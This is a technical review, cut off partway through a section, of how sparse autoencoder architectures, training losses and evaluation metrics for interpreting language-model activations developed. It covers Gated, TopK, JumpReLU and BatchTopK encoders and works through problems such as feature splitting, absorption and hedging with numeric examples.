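# Sparse autoencoders: how their architectures, training recipes and evaluation metrics converged and came apart

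## What a sparse autoencoder is and what a settled recipe would look like

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes in one vector of that activity, represents it with a few directions from a long learned list, and rebuilds the vector from them. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person can understand, such as text in Arabic script or a DNA sequence. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations inside a trained network that produce its behavior. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, January 2025) called the wider family of such methods the most popular way to split a network into parts without using labels. By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability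 in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) had surveyed 138 studies.

### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, and the model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are its activations. Its weights are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input.

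A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the incoming vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of the vector between the two matrices is a neuron. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, from which all later layers take their input. If x is the stream at some token and m(x) is the output of an MLP layer, the stream after that layer is x + m(x).

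Early work looked for meaning in individual neurons, an approach Sharkey and colleagues connect with the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the single neuron as the unit of structure and function in the nervous system. Some artificial neurons respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve in an image, but many do not. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

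Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because they have no special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could multiply such a representation by a random invertible matrix and apply the inverse to the weights that follow, which would change the coordinates but not what the model computes. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something.

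### The superposition hypothesis

*Toy Models of Superposition* offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons. It treats a feature as a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in activation space. The further the activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these almost perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, an active feature also produces faint activity along the directions of other features, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features seldom occur together and interference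 does little harm.

Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks. They generated artificial features, each of them zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and compressed them into fewer dimensions with a matrix W. The network then had to recover the original values as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), with more important features counting for more in the error. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity:

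- When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three.
- When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon.

None of this happens without the ReLU. In a linear network, every overlap between features adds error, whereas a ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so that interference adds no error when only one feature is active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) quantify the difference in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* for the smallest case, two features that share one dimension. As the features grow sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

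Large trained networks may not do the same. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks." Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because they can have other causes. Shi and colleagues note that perpendicular feature directions, which do not overlap, still make neurons polysemantic if they are rotated away from the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues constructed a case in which a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next token, and four mutually exclusive features each indicate a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8, if the neuron fires for only one feature, and ln 2, about 0.7, if it fires for two. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still left open whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful,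 and some researchers have since challenged it outright.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

If the hypothesis holds for a layer, each of its activation vectors is a sum of a few of many possible feature directions. Finding those directions from the vectors alone is an old mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. Standard tools such as principal component analysis (PCA) cannot solve it because they return at most as many directions as the vectors have dimensions.

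An SAE attacks the problem with a single hidden layer that is wider than its input. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

and the decoder rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = Df + b.

E and D are learned matrices, and a and b are learned offsets. Each entry of f is the strength at which one latent fires, and the matching column of D is the direction that latent contributes to the reconstruction. Together, the columns form the dictionary, and the number of columns is its width. Many papers call the latents "features," but features are things the model supposedly uses, and the latents an SAE learns may not match them.

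Training minimizes the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 term, the sum of all the firing strengths, encourages sparsity, and the coefficient λ sets its weight relative to the squared error. The columns of D keep a fixed length of 1; otherwise, training could reduce the L1 term by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken's group trained close variants of this network. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same equations for the basic framework that newer variants modify.

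Researchers report L0 and explained variance for almost every SAE. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on one token. Researchers want to keep L0 small, but a count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so they use the L1 penalty as a substitute. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always outputting the mean.

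### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two entries and an SAE has three latents, with offsets of zero and directions 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (2, 0) equals 2d₁. Because the three directions sum to zero, it also equals 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ and infinitely many other combinations. Squared error is zero for all of them, but the L1 penalty is 2λ for the strengths (2, 0, 0) and 5λ for (3, 1, 1), so it favors the first.

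If the encoder uses the same three directions as its rows, their dot products with (2, 0) are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the first latent fires and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). On a dataset in which 2d₁, 2d₂ and 2d₃ occur equally often, this SAE has an L0 of 1 and an explained variance of 1.

The penalty makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate. With λ = 0.4, a firing strength of 2 gives a total loss of 0.8. A strength of 1.8 gives 0.04 in squared error and 0.72 in penalty, a total of 0.76, so training moves the strength down to 1.8 and explained variance falls to 0.99. This systematic underestimate, known as shrinkage, became one reason for replacing the plain ReLU in the encoder with other activation functions.

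A harder case is an activation that contains two features at once, such as 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87). The encoder's products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the first latent fires too weakly, the second doesn't fire, and the squared error is 0.75. An encoder with its own rows can fix this. Replacing the first two rows with (1, 0.58) and (0, 1.15) gives the correct strengths of 2, 1 and 0. But the same rows fail on d₂ + d₃. A single encoder that uses little compute has to handle every combination, so it works only to the extent that the combinations it gets wrong are rare.

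### The first results, 2022 and 2023

*Toy Models of Superposition* named three ways to deal with superposition: dictionary learning, building models without superposition, and combining the two. Lee Sharkey and others then trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and described the work in an interim report. Bricken and colleagues credit that group with identifying the method early. Two fuller studies followed within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023.

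Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To test whether a latent was interpretable, they had a language model describe it from text on which it fired, then use the description to predict how strongly it would fire on other text. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is the latent's automated interpretability score. On average, the latents scored higher than random directions, the stream's own coordinates, PCA and a related technique, independent component analysis. But the lead shrank with depth. The lead over independent component analysis had disappeared by layer 4, and in the final layer the latents' advantage was minimal. Individual scores were also modest, with the first five latents in one dictionary scoring between −0.11 and 0.57.

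Bricken's team at Anthropic trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a single MLP layer with 512 neurons. Their best-known latent fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it fires most strongly. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. A second transformer, trained from a different random initialization, yielded a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic-script latent. When the team replaced the layer's activations with reconstructions from their main SAE, which had 4,096 latents, the model kept 79% of the layer's predictive benefit.

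They had also tried classic dictionary-learning algorithms but deliberately chose the SAE, a weaker method. It scales to very large datasets, and because it resembles an MLP layer, it is less likely to find structure that the model itself cannot use.

### Three signs of a settled recipe

Popularity alone does not make this a standard method. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) used Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, the concepts, methods and standards that a field shares, to argue that mechanistic interpretability has already had two small paradigms and that the second is in crisis. Part of the discussion under it was about the simpler point that a field's dominant paradigm may not be a good one.

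An engineering recipe is settled if independent groups choose the same design without arguing for it, researchers compare new proposals against it, and the groups' shared metrics track what users of the method want. The SAE did not meet this standard in 2023. The two teams used the same basic architecture and almost the same loss, but they disagreed about parts of the design. Cunningham and colleagues made the encoder the transpose of the decoder, arguing that the direction that detects a feature should also define it and that sharing the weights halves the memory needed. Bricken and colleagues kept the two separate because they found that the encoder directions of similar latents tilt away from each other, which reduces confusion between the latents, much as in the example above. Neel Nanda replicated their work on another one-layer model and sided with them. He found that a typical latent's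 encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 would mean that they coincide.

Metrics were even less settled. Bricken's team looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working, but reported that they "have yet to find anything satisfactory." A measure of total information looked promising in principle but did not match their own judgment of which latents were interpretable. They relied instead on manual inspection, how many latents fired and how often, reconstruction error, and toy problems with known answers.

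Even a recipe that passed the test might not find real features. Groups can agree on a design because it takes little compute or because someone has released good code for it. Lamsiyah and colleagues also observe that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not recovery of the structure that the model uses. They distinguish four achievements that papers often conflate: recovering a specified structure, giving a latent a description that predicts its behavior, identifying a computation that the model performs, and being useful for a task. Success at one does not imply success at the others. For example, a latent can help to steer a model even when the explanation of its mechanism is wrong.

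There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. Under the first, any function of the input is a feature, so the term excludes nothing. The second is limited to properties that people understand, which excludes whatever a model has discovered and people have not. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but conceded that it was slightly circular. Bricken's team declined to say whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

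Their evidence is mixed. The latents had sensible effects on the model's output, such as raising the probability of Arabic characters, even though the SAE had never seen that output in training. This supports the view that they are real features. But a control in the same paper gives a reason not to take interpretability scores at face value. The team shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Latents from the intact model did better in human grading, but those from the scrambled model had the higher median automated interpretability score. Many of the scrambled model's latents each fired on only one particular token, which made them trivially easy to describe. Among latents that fired on more than one token, those from the intact model scored higher.

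## How the encoder chooses which latents fire

An SAE's encoder uses a matrix and offsets to compute one number per latent, its pre-activation. An activation function then sets most of these numbers to zero. The SAEs of 2023 used a ReLU for this step and trained with an L1 penalty, which shrank the activation of every latent that fired. Four designs that changed this step appeared in 2024: Gated SAEs in April, TopK in June, JumpReLU in July and BatchTopK in December. By the end of that year, the leading designs all removed values below some threshold and left the rest unchanged. They differed mainly in how training finds the threshold.

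### Shrinkage under an L1 penalty

Take a single latent whose direction has length 1 and doesn't overlap with any other active direction. If the activation extends a distance a along that direction and the latent fires with strength f, the loss is

(a − f)² + λf.

Its derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which equals zero at

f = a − λ/2.

If a is below λ/2, the best non-negative strength is zero. Every active latent falls short by λ/2, so weaker ones lose a larger share of their strength. With λ = 0.4, the strength of 2 in the earlier example loses a tenth, while a strength of 0.4 would lose half.

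An L0 penalty adds a fixed λ to the loss whenever the latent fires, regardless of strength. The best positive strength is then f = a, which gives a loss of λ, while f = 0 gives a loss of a². The latent should fire at full strength if a is greater than √λ and stay at zero otherwise. Sparsity therefore doesn't require shrinkage, which comes from using L1 as a substitute for L0.

A ReLU encoder can produce the shrunken values by lowering its offset by λ/2. The lower offset also removes weak false positives, but a ReLU cannot do this without also shrinking the values. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a feature that is present half the time. When the feature is absent, interference from other features gives pre-activations with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the mean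 is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A ReLU that cuts off at 0 measures the feature's strength correctly but fires on half of the inputs without the feature. Moving the cutoff to 1 reduces that share to 16%, but the ReLU then measures strength as the distance from 1, so a typical 2 becomes a 1. Doubling the output would restore the average but also double the spread.

A ReLU passes gradients unchanged where the pre-activation is positive and blocks them where it is negative. This makes the standard SAE simple to train, but it also means that the L1 term pushes down the activation of every latent that fires, including those that help reconstruct the input.

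### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan's team at Google DeepMind proposed an encoder with separate calculations for whether a latent fires and how strongly. For one latent with encoder direction w, and with b as the decoder's offset, the two calculations are

g = w·(x − b) + b_gate

m = eʳ w·(x − b) + b_mag.

The latent's activation is ReLU(m) if the gate value g is positive, and zero otherwise. Because g and m are computed using the same direction w, each latent needs only two more parameters than in a standard SAE, a scale r and a second offset.

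The on-off step has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, where its slope is undefined, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for the gate's offset. Training therefore adds two terms to the squared error. One is an L1 penalty on the positive gate values, which pushes gates shut. The other penalizes the error in reconstructing x from the positive gate values alone, which pushes gates open where they help. This second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values cannot distort the dictionary. Computing it makes each training step take about 50% more compute.

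To offset that extra compute, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents. Gated SAEs still gave better reconstructions at equal L0 in Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model, and at many sites they needed only half as many active latents for the same quality. The team measured quality by loss recovered, which is 0% if the reconstruction harms the model's predictions as much as replacing the activations with zeros, and 100% if it does no harm. In the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a standard SAE with an L0 of 10.4 recovered 91.9% of the loss, and a Gated SAE with an L0 of 10.0 recovered 96.7%. They also measured shrinkage by finding the factor that would best rescale each SAE's output. The standard SAE's reconstructions were at 77% of their ideal size, while the Gated SAE's were within 1% of theirs.

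Removing shrinkage explained only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement over the standard SAE. The team took a standard SAE trained on the one-layer model, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and learned new scales and offsets for the latents' strengths. This eliminated shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated SAE. The L1 penalty had evidently led the standard SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling could not fix.

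The team conceded that deleting the many weakly firing latents of a standard SAE after training might close some of the gap. The evidence that Gated latents are easier to understand was inconclusive. In a blinded comparison, raters scored them 0.13 higher on average on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

### TopK

Two months later, a team at OpenAI dropped the penalty altogether. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, revived an activation function that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013. It keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero:

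f = TopK(E(x − b)).

TopK's loss is just the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², with no penalty on activation strength to cause shrinkage. TopK also makes sparsity easier to control, because k sets L0 directly. With an L1 penalty, researchers have to try several values of λ to reach the sparsity they want.

Gradients flow through the k selected latents as if the selection were fixed, and the other latents get no gradient. A latent that never ranks among the top k never improves, so Gao's team added an auxiliary loss to revive such latents.

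With 32,768 latents and at the same sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU and about as well as Gated. Its advantage over ReLU grew with the number of latents, and Gao and colleagues later trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. TopK latents also had fewer spurious weak activations. When the team summarized latents as short token patterns, the patterns for TopK had over 1.5 times the recall of those for ReLU, with only slightly lower precision.

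TopK's weakness is that it gives every token the same number of latents. A token at the start of a text, with no context before it, uses as many as one in the middle of a complicated sentence.

### JumpReLU

A JumpReLU has a threshold θ. It returns the pre-activation z unchanged if z is greater than θ and zero otherwise:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 if z ≤ θ.

The Gated encoder was already a JumpReLU in disguise. Its gate opens if w·(x − b) + b_gate > 0. Multiplying by eʳ, which is positive, and substituting m − b_mag for eʳ w·(x − b) turns this condition into

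m > b_mag − eʳ b_gate.

A Gated latent therefore fires with strength m whenever m exceeds a fixed threshold, θ = b_mag − eʳ b_gate. If θ is negative, the ReLU's cutoff at zero applies instead. A trained Gated SAE with shared directions computes the same kind of function as a JumpReLU SAE, and the two differ only in how they are trained.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained the thresholds directly, one per latent, with the loss

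L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents. This penalty leaves strengths intact, but it provides no gradient on a single token: moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing there, because no pre-activation lies exactly at the threshold.

Over many tokens, however, the average loss does change smoothly. Suppose that θ rises by a tiny amount δ. The latent switches off on those tokens whose pre-activation lay between θ and θ + δ, a share of p(θ)δ, where p is the density of the pre-activations. Each of these tokens saves λ in penalty and adds some squared error. The slope of the average loss is therefore

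(average added error at the threshold − λ) × p(θ).

For a latent that doesn't overlap with others, switching it off at the threshold adds an error of θ². The slope is zero when θ² = λ, so training settles at θ = √λ, the cutoff derived earlier.

The team estimated the density p(θ) from a finite batch of tokens by counting the pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold and dividing by the window's width, ε. With θ = 1 and ε = 0.1, a pre-activation of 1.03 contributes to the gradient, but one of 1.2 does not. In practice they used ε = 0.001 on normalized activations. Narrowing the window reduces the estimate's bias but makes it noisier.

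To build this into ordinary training code, they used straight-through estimators, which apply the true step when computing the output and substitute an artificial slope when computing gradients. Let K be 1 inside the window and 0 outside. The artificial slopes with respect to θ are

−(θ/ε) K for the JumpReLU output

−(1/ε) K for the count of active latents.

The team proved that averaging these gradients over a batch gives exactly the window-based estimate of the slope above. The encoder and decoder weights get no gradient from the count, so only the reconstruction error trains them, as in TopK.

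On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents at three layers and three sites per layer. At equal L0, JumpReLU consistently harmed the model's predictions less than Gated did, and as little as TopK or slightly less. It also doesn't need TopK's sorting step or Gated's second reconstruction. Five people rated 405 latents and found the three designs about equally interpretable. The team called JumpReLU "a mild improvement", which is fair for results from one model. A few JumpReLU and TopK latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, a problem Gated mostly avoided. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary.

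### BatchTopK

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) removed TopK's fixed quota of k latents per token. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across the batch, so tokens still use k latents on average, but individual tokens can use more or fewer. As in TopK, gradients flow only through the selected entries, and the loss has no sparsity penalty.

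If latents were still selected by batch after training, a token's latents would depend on the other text in the batch. The trained encoder instead uses a fixed threshold, calculated by averaging the smallest value kept in each of many batches. This makes it a JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents.

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with k set to 16, 32 and 64. With k = 32, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK on both models and harmed their predictions less. BatchTopK activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It activated very few on the tokens that mark the start of a text, as one would hope. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK also did better than JumpReLU on both measures. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level but harmed predictions less only at k = 16. The team didn't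 test whether BatchTopK's latents were interpretable but expected them to resemble those of TopK.

The BatchTopK paper also argued that JumpReLU has no direct way to set L0, so users have to search for the right λ. But the JumpReLU paper had already shown how to aim for a chosen L0, by replacing the sparsity penalty with λ(‖f‖₀/T − 1)², where T is the target. In a test on Gemma 2 9B, this brought L0 close to the target with similar reconstruction quality. Direct control of sparsity is therefore more a convenience of BatchTopK than a real advantage over JumpReLU.

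### The five rules on the same numbers

Suppose an SAE has five latents with perpendicular directions, and two tokens, A and B, produce the pre-activations in the first row below. A positive number is the true strength of a feature, and a negative number means the feature is absent. The penalty coefficient is λ = 1, which gives a threshold of √1 = 1 for JumpReLU and for a Gated encoder with matching offsets. TopK and BatchTopK use k = 2.

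| Rule | Token A | Token B | Total active | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 3.0, 1.4, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5 | 0.2, −0.4, 1.1, 0.6, −1.3 | | |
| ReLU with L1 | 2.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 5 | 1.38 |
| Gated | 3.0, 1.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1.1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.30 |
| TopK | 3.0, 1.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1.1, 0.6, 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| JumpReLU | 3.0, 1.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1.1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.30 |
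| BatchTopK | 3.0, 1.4, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1.1, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.49 |

In the ReLU row, each value is lower by λ/2 = 0.5, the amount a trained encoder would subtract. ReLU has the largest error despite using the most latents. TopK uses token B's second slot for a strength of 0.6 and drops a 0.9 from token A. BatchTopK keeps the 0.9 instead, which roughly halves the error with the same number of active latents. When directions don't overlap, BatchTopK can never do worse than TopK on a batch, because keeping the largest values overall removes the most error.

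Lowering the JumpReLU thresholds from 1 to 0.8 would make the JumpReLU and BatchTopK rows identical. In a real SAE the two can differ, because JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK uses the same one for all of them.

Even the definition of TopK varies. Gao's team ranks pre-activations by value. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the model Llama-3.1-8B, first applies a ReLU, which rarely changes the result because the largest values are almost always positive. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, ranks by absolute size. For token B, that would select −1.3 and 1.1. If a ReLU then removed the negative value, one of the two slots would be unused.

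### How far the designs have converged

Researchers have started to treat some of these rules as defaults. *Llama Scope* adopted TopK because of the OpenAI results, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* adopted it to avoid shrinkage. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) redesigned the decoder for models with a recurrent memory but kept TopK selection. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used BatchTopK, with a fixed threshold after training, for every SAE it reports. All four papers avoid the L1 penalty, but they do not all use the same replacement.

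The original papers offer little basis for ranking the replacements, because each compared its design with different rivals:

- The Gated team compared it with ReLU.
- The TopK team compared it with ReLU, Gated and ProLU, a related threshold function by Glen Taggart.
- The JumpReLU team compared it with Gated and TopK.
- The BatchTopK team compared it with TopK and JumpReLU.

None of these papers trained all five designs on the same activations. They used different models and different amounts of training, from 1 billion tokens in the BatchTopK study to 8 billion in the JumpReLU study, so combining their results into a single ranking would be unsafe. Bussmann's team also objected that the JumpReLU study had compared SAEs with clearly different sparsity. This objection applies to the study's interpretability ratings, which used the SAEs with L0 nearest to 20, 75 and 150. It applies less to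 the reconstruction results, which show quality over a range of L0 values.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a better-matched test in *SynthSAEBench*, using artificial activations with known features. They trained several designs with 4,096 latents each on 200 million samples, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five random seeds per value. An automatic controller adjusted the penalties of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs until they reached the same L0 as the rest. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed nearly equally well, in line with earlier results on language models. The test did not include plain TopK or Gated SAEs, so it doesn't complete the ranking either. Existing benchmarks on real models can't easily complete it, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that scores on SAEBench, the standard suite, vary too much between training runs to reveal small differences between designs.

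Their results also cast doubt on reconstruction quality, the measure that drove SAE designs in 2024. One SAE they tested uses matching pursuit, which picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. This lets it account for overlap between directions, which a single-step encoder handles poorly. Matching pursuit improved reconstruction by exploiting the noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features. Matryoshka SAEs, which change the loss so that smaller parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation, matched the true features best despite poor reconstruction.

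Gao's team pointed out an extreme version of the problem in 2024. A dictionary with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own direction and reconstruct each one perfectly with k = 1, but it would explain nothing.

### New activation functions in 2026

Researchers continue to propose alternatives, and their reported gains depend heavily on which standard design is the baseline. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) learn the shape of the activation function during training. All latents share one function, a ratio of two polynomials with 20 adjustable parameters, and its negative outputs are set to zero. Because the function is smooth wherever its output is positive, ordinary gradients can train it without an artificial slope. They start from an SAE trained by others, set the new function to approximate the SAE's original one, and continue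 training at the same L0.

In their main comparison, reconstruction error fell by 3% to 75% when the starting point was a ReLU SAE, but only by 0.9% to 13.3% when it was a JumpReLU or TopK SAE. The largest reductions came from SAEs that were hardly sparse. The 75% reduction was for an SAE with an L0 of 501 on Pythia-160m, whose residual stream has only 768 dimensions. On the same model, error fell by 25% for a ReLU SAE with an L0 of about 40, and by 0.6% for a TopK SAE with an L0 of about 20. But a TopK SAE on GPT-2 small with an L0 of 32 improved by 9%.

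Extra training accounts for little of the gain over ReLU. In a control on Pythia-160m, Yin and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with the activation function frozen. Error fell by 2%, compared with 35% when the function could change. The full procedure reduced error by only 2% for JumpReLU and 5% for TopK. Starting from a ReLU, the function developed a smooth but steep jump near zero, much like JumpReLU's built-in one. This is the best evidence so far that a jump suits these activations, since nothing in the starting point favored one. The team checked that classifiers trained on the latents were as accurate as before, but did not otherwise study interpretability.

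The standard rules discard negative pre-activations. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping those far enough below zero, arguing that an SAE with only positive strengths needs two latents for a pair of opposites such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". Its gate opens when a pre-activation falls outside a band around zero, so a latent can contribute its direction with a positive or a negative sign. With a band from −1 to 1, the gate would keep token B's −1.3 in the table as a negative strength.

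They tested the design at three sites each in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, comparing an SAE with 16,384 latents to an ordinary Gated SAE with 32,768. At three of the six sites, the smaller SAE reconstructed at least as well across the full range of sparsity the two shared. At the other three, its explained variance was at most 0.025 lower. At an L0 of 64, its share of dead latents, those that never fire, was 35 to 82 percentage points lower at all six sites.

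The savings are real, but the explanation about opposites has little support. In a blinded check, Wieciech and colleagues rarely found that the two signs of a latent had opposite meanings that a person could name. Much of the benefit may come from packing unrelated features into one latent, which would make latents harder to interpret. The choice of baseline also makes the reduction in dead latents look larger. In the JumpReLU study, the original Gated training method left about 40% of latents dead at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, while JumpReLU and TopK left few. The main comparison for the sign-aware design omits JumpReLU and BatchTopK, so we don't know how it compares with its most important competitors.

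## Whether a dictionary finds stable features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can retrain an SAE after changing something that should not matter, such as the dictionary width or the random seed, and check whether the same latents reappear. Many do not, and some of these failures follow directly from the loss.

### Splitting and absorption

In 2023, Bricken's team trained SAEs of several widths on the same layer and saw an early sign that the features depend on width. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text, an effect called feature splitting.

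Feature splitting can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to identify, and a researcher can combine them to detect the letter.

The same team found a more serious problem, which they named absorption. A latent seems to track a general concept but fails to activate on some cases because a more specific latent activates instead. They studied the first letters of tokens, where the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a linear classifier fitted to labeled activations) and compared it with latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

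In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 fires on tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). But the latent does not fire on "short", although a probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds only to variants of "short".

Latent 1085 carried the information about the letter instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction. When the team set latent 1085 to zero, the model's preference for S as the first letter dropped sharply. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero had no significant effect.

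Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their absorption rate is the share of tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which no first-letter latent fires and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This rate probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases in which several latents absorb the letter together or the main latent fires only weakly. The metric also fails beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved the information to another token.

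### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose a parent feature has direction p and a child feature has direction c, where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. The child never appears without the parent, so the activation is either p or p + c. An SAE with one latent per feature reconstructs both cases exactly. On p + c, both latents fire with strength 1.

If the child's latent instead writes in the direction (p + c)/√2, it can reconstruct p + c exactly by firing alone with strength √2, so the parent's latent can stay off. Squared error is still zero, but L0 on that token falls from 2 to 1, and the L1 term falls from 2 to 1.41. If the parent is present on 25% of tokens and the child on 5%, average L0 falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

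The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the parent latent's encoder row is p − c, its pre-activation is 1 on p and 0 on p + c, so the latent is off when the child appears. Replacing the L1 penalty with TopK does not remove the incentive, because a TopK SAE that is short of slots can use the slot this frees to reduce error elsewhere.

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with these frequencies and two other, independent features. It learned the absorbing solution for the parent and child and recovered the other two correctly. When all four features were independent, it recovered them all.

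### Hedging

Absorption requires one latent for the parent feature and another for the child. If the SAE has room for only one of them, that latent instead mixes in part of the correlated feature that has no latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) called this distortion hedging.

In one of their examples, p appears alone on 30% of inputs and p + c on 10%, and a single latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. If that direction is p, the reconstruction always omits c, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the direction towards c makes the reconstruction of p slightly worse but that of p + c much better. The best direction is about 0.96p + 0.29c, which lowers the error to 0.07. The L1 penalty does not change where the minimum lies.

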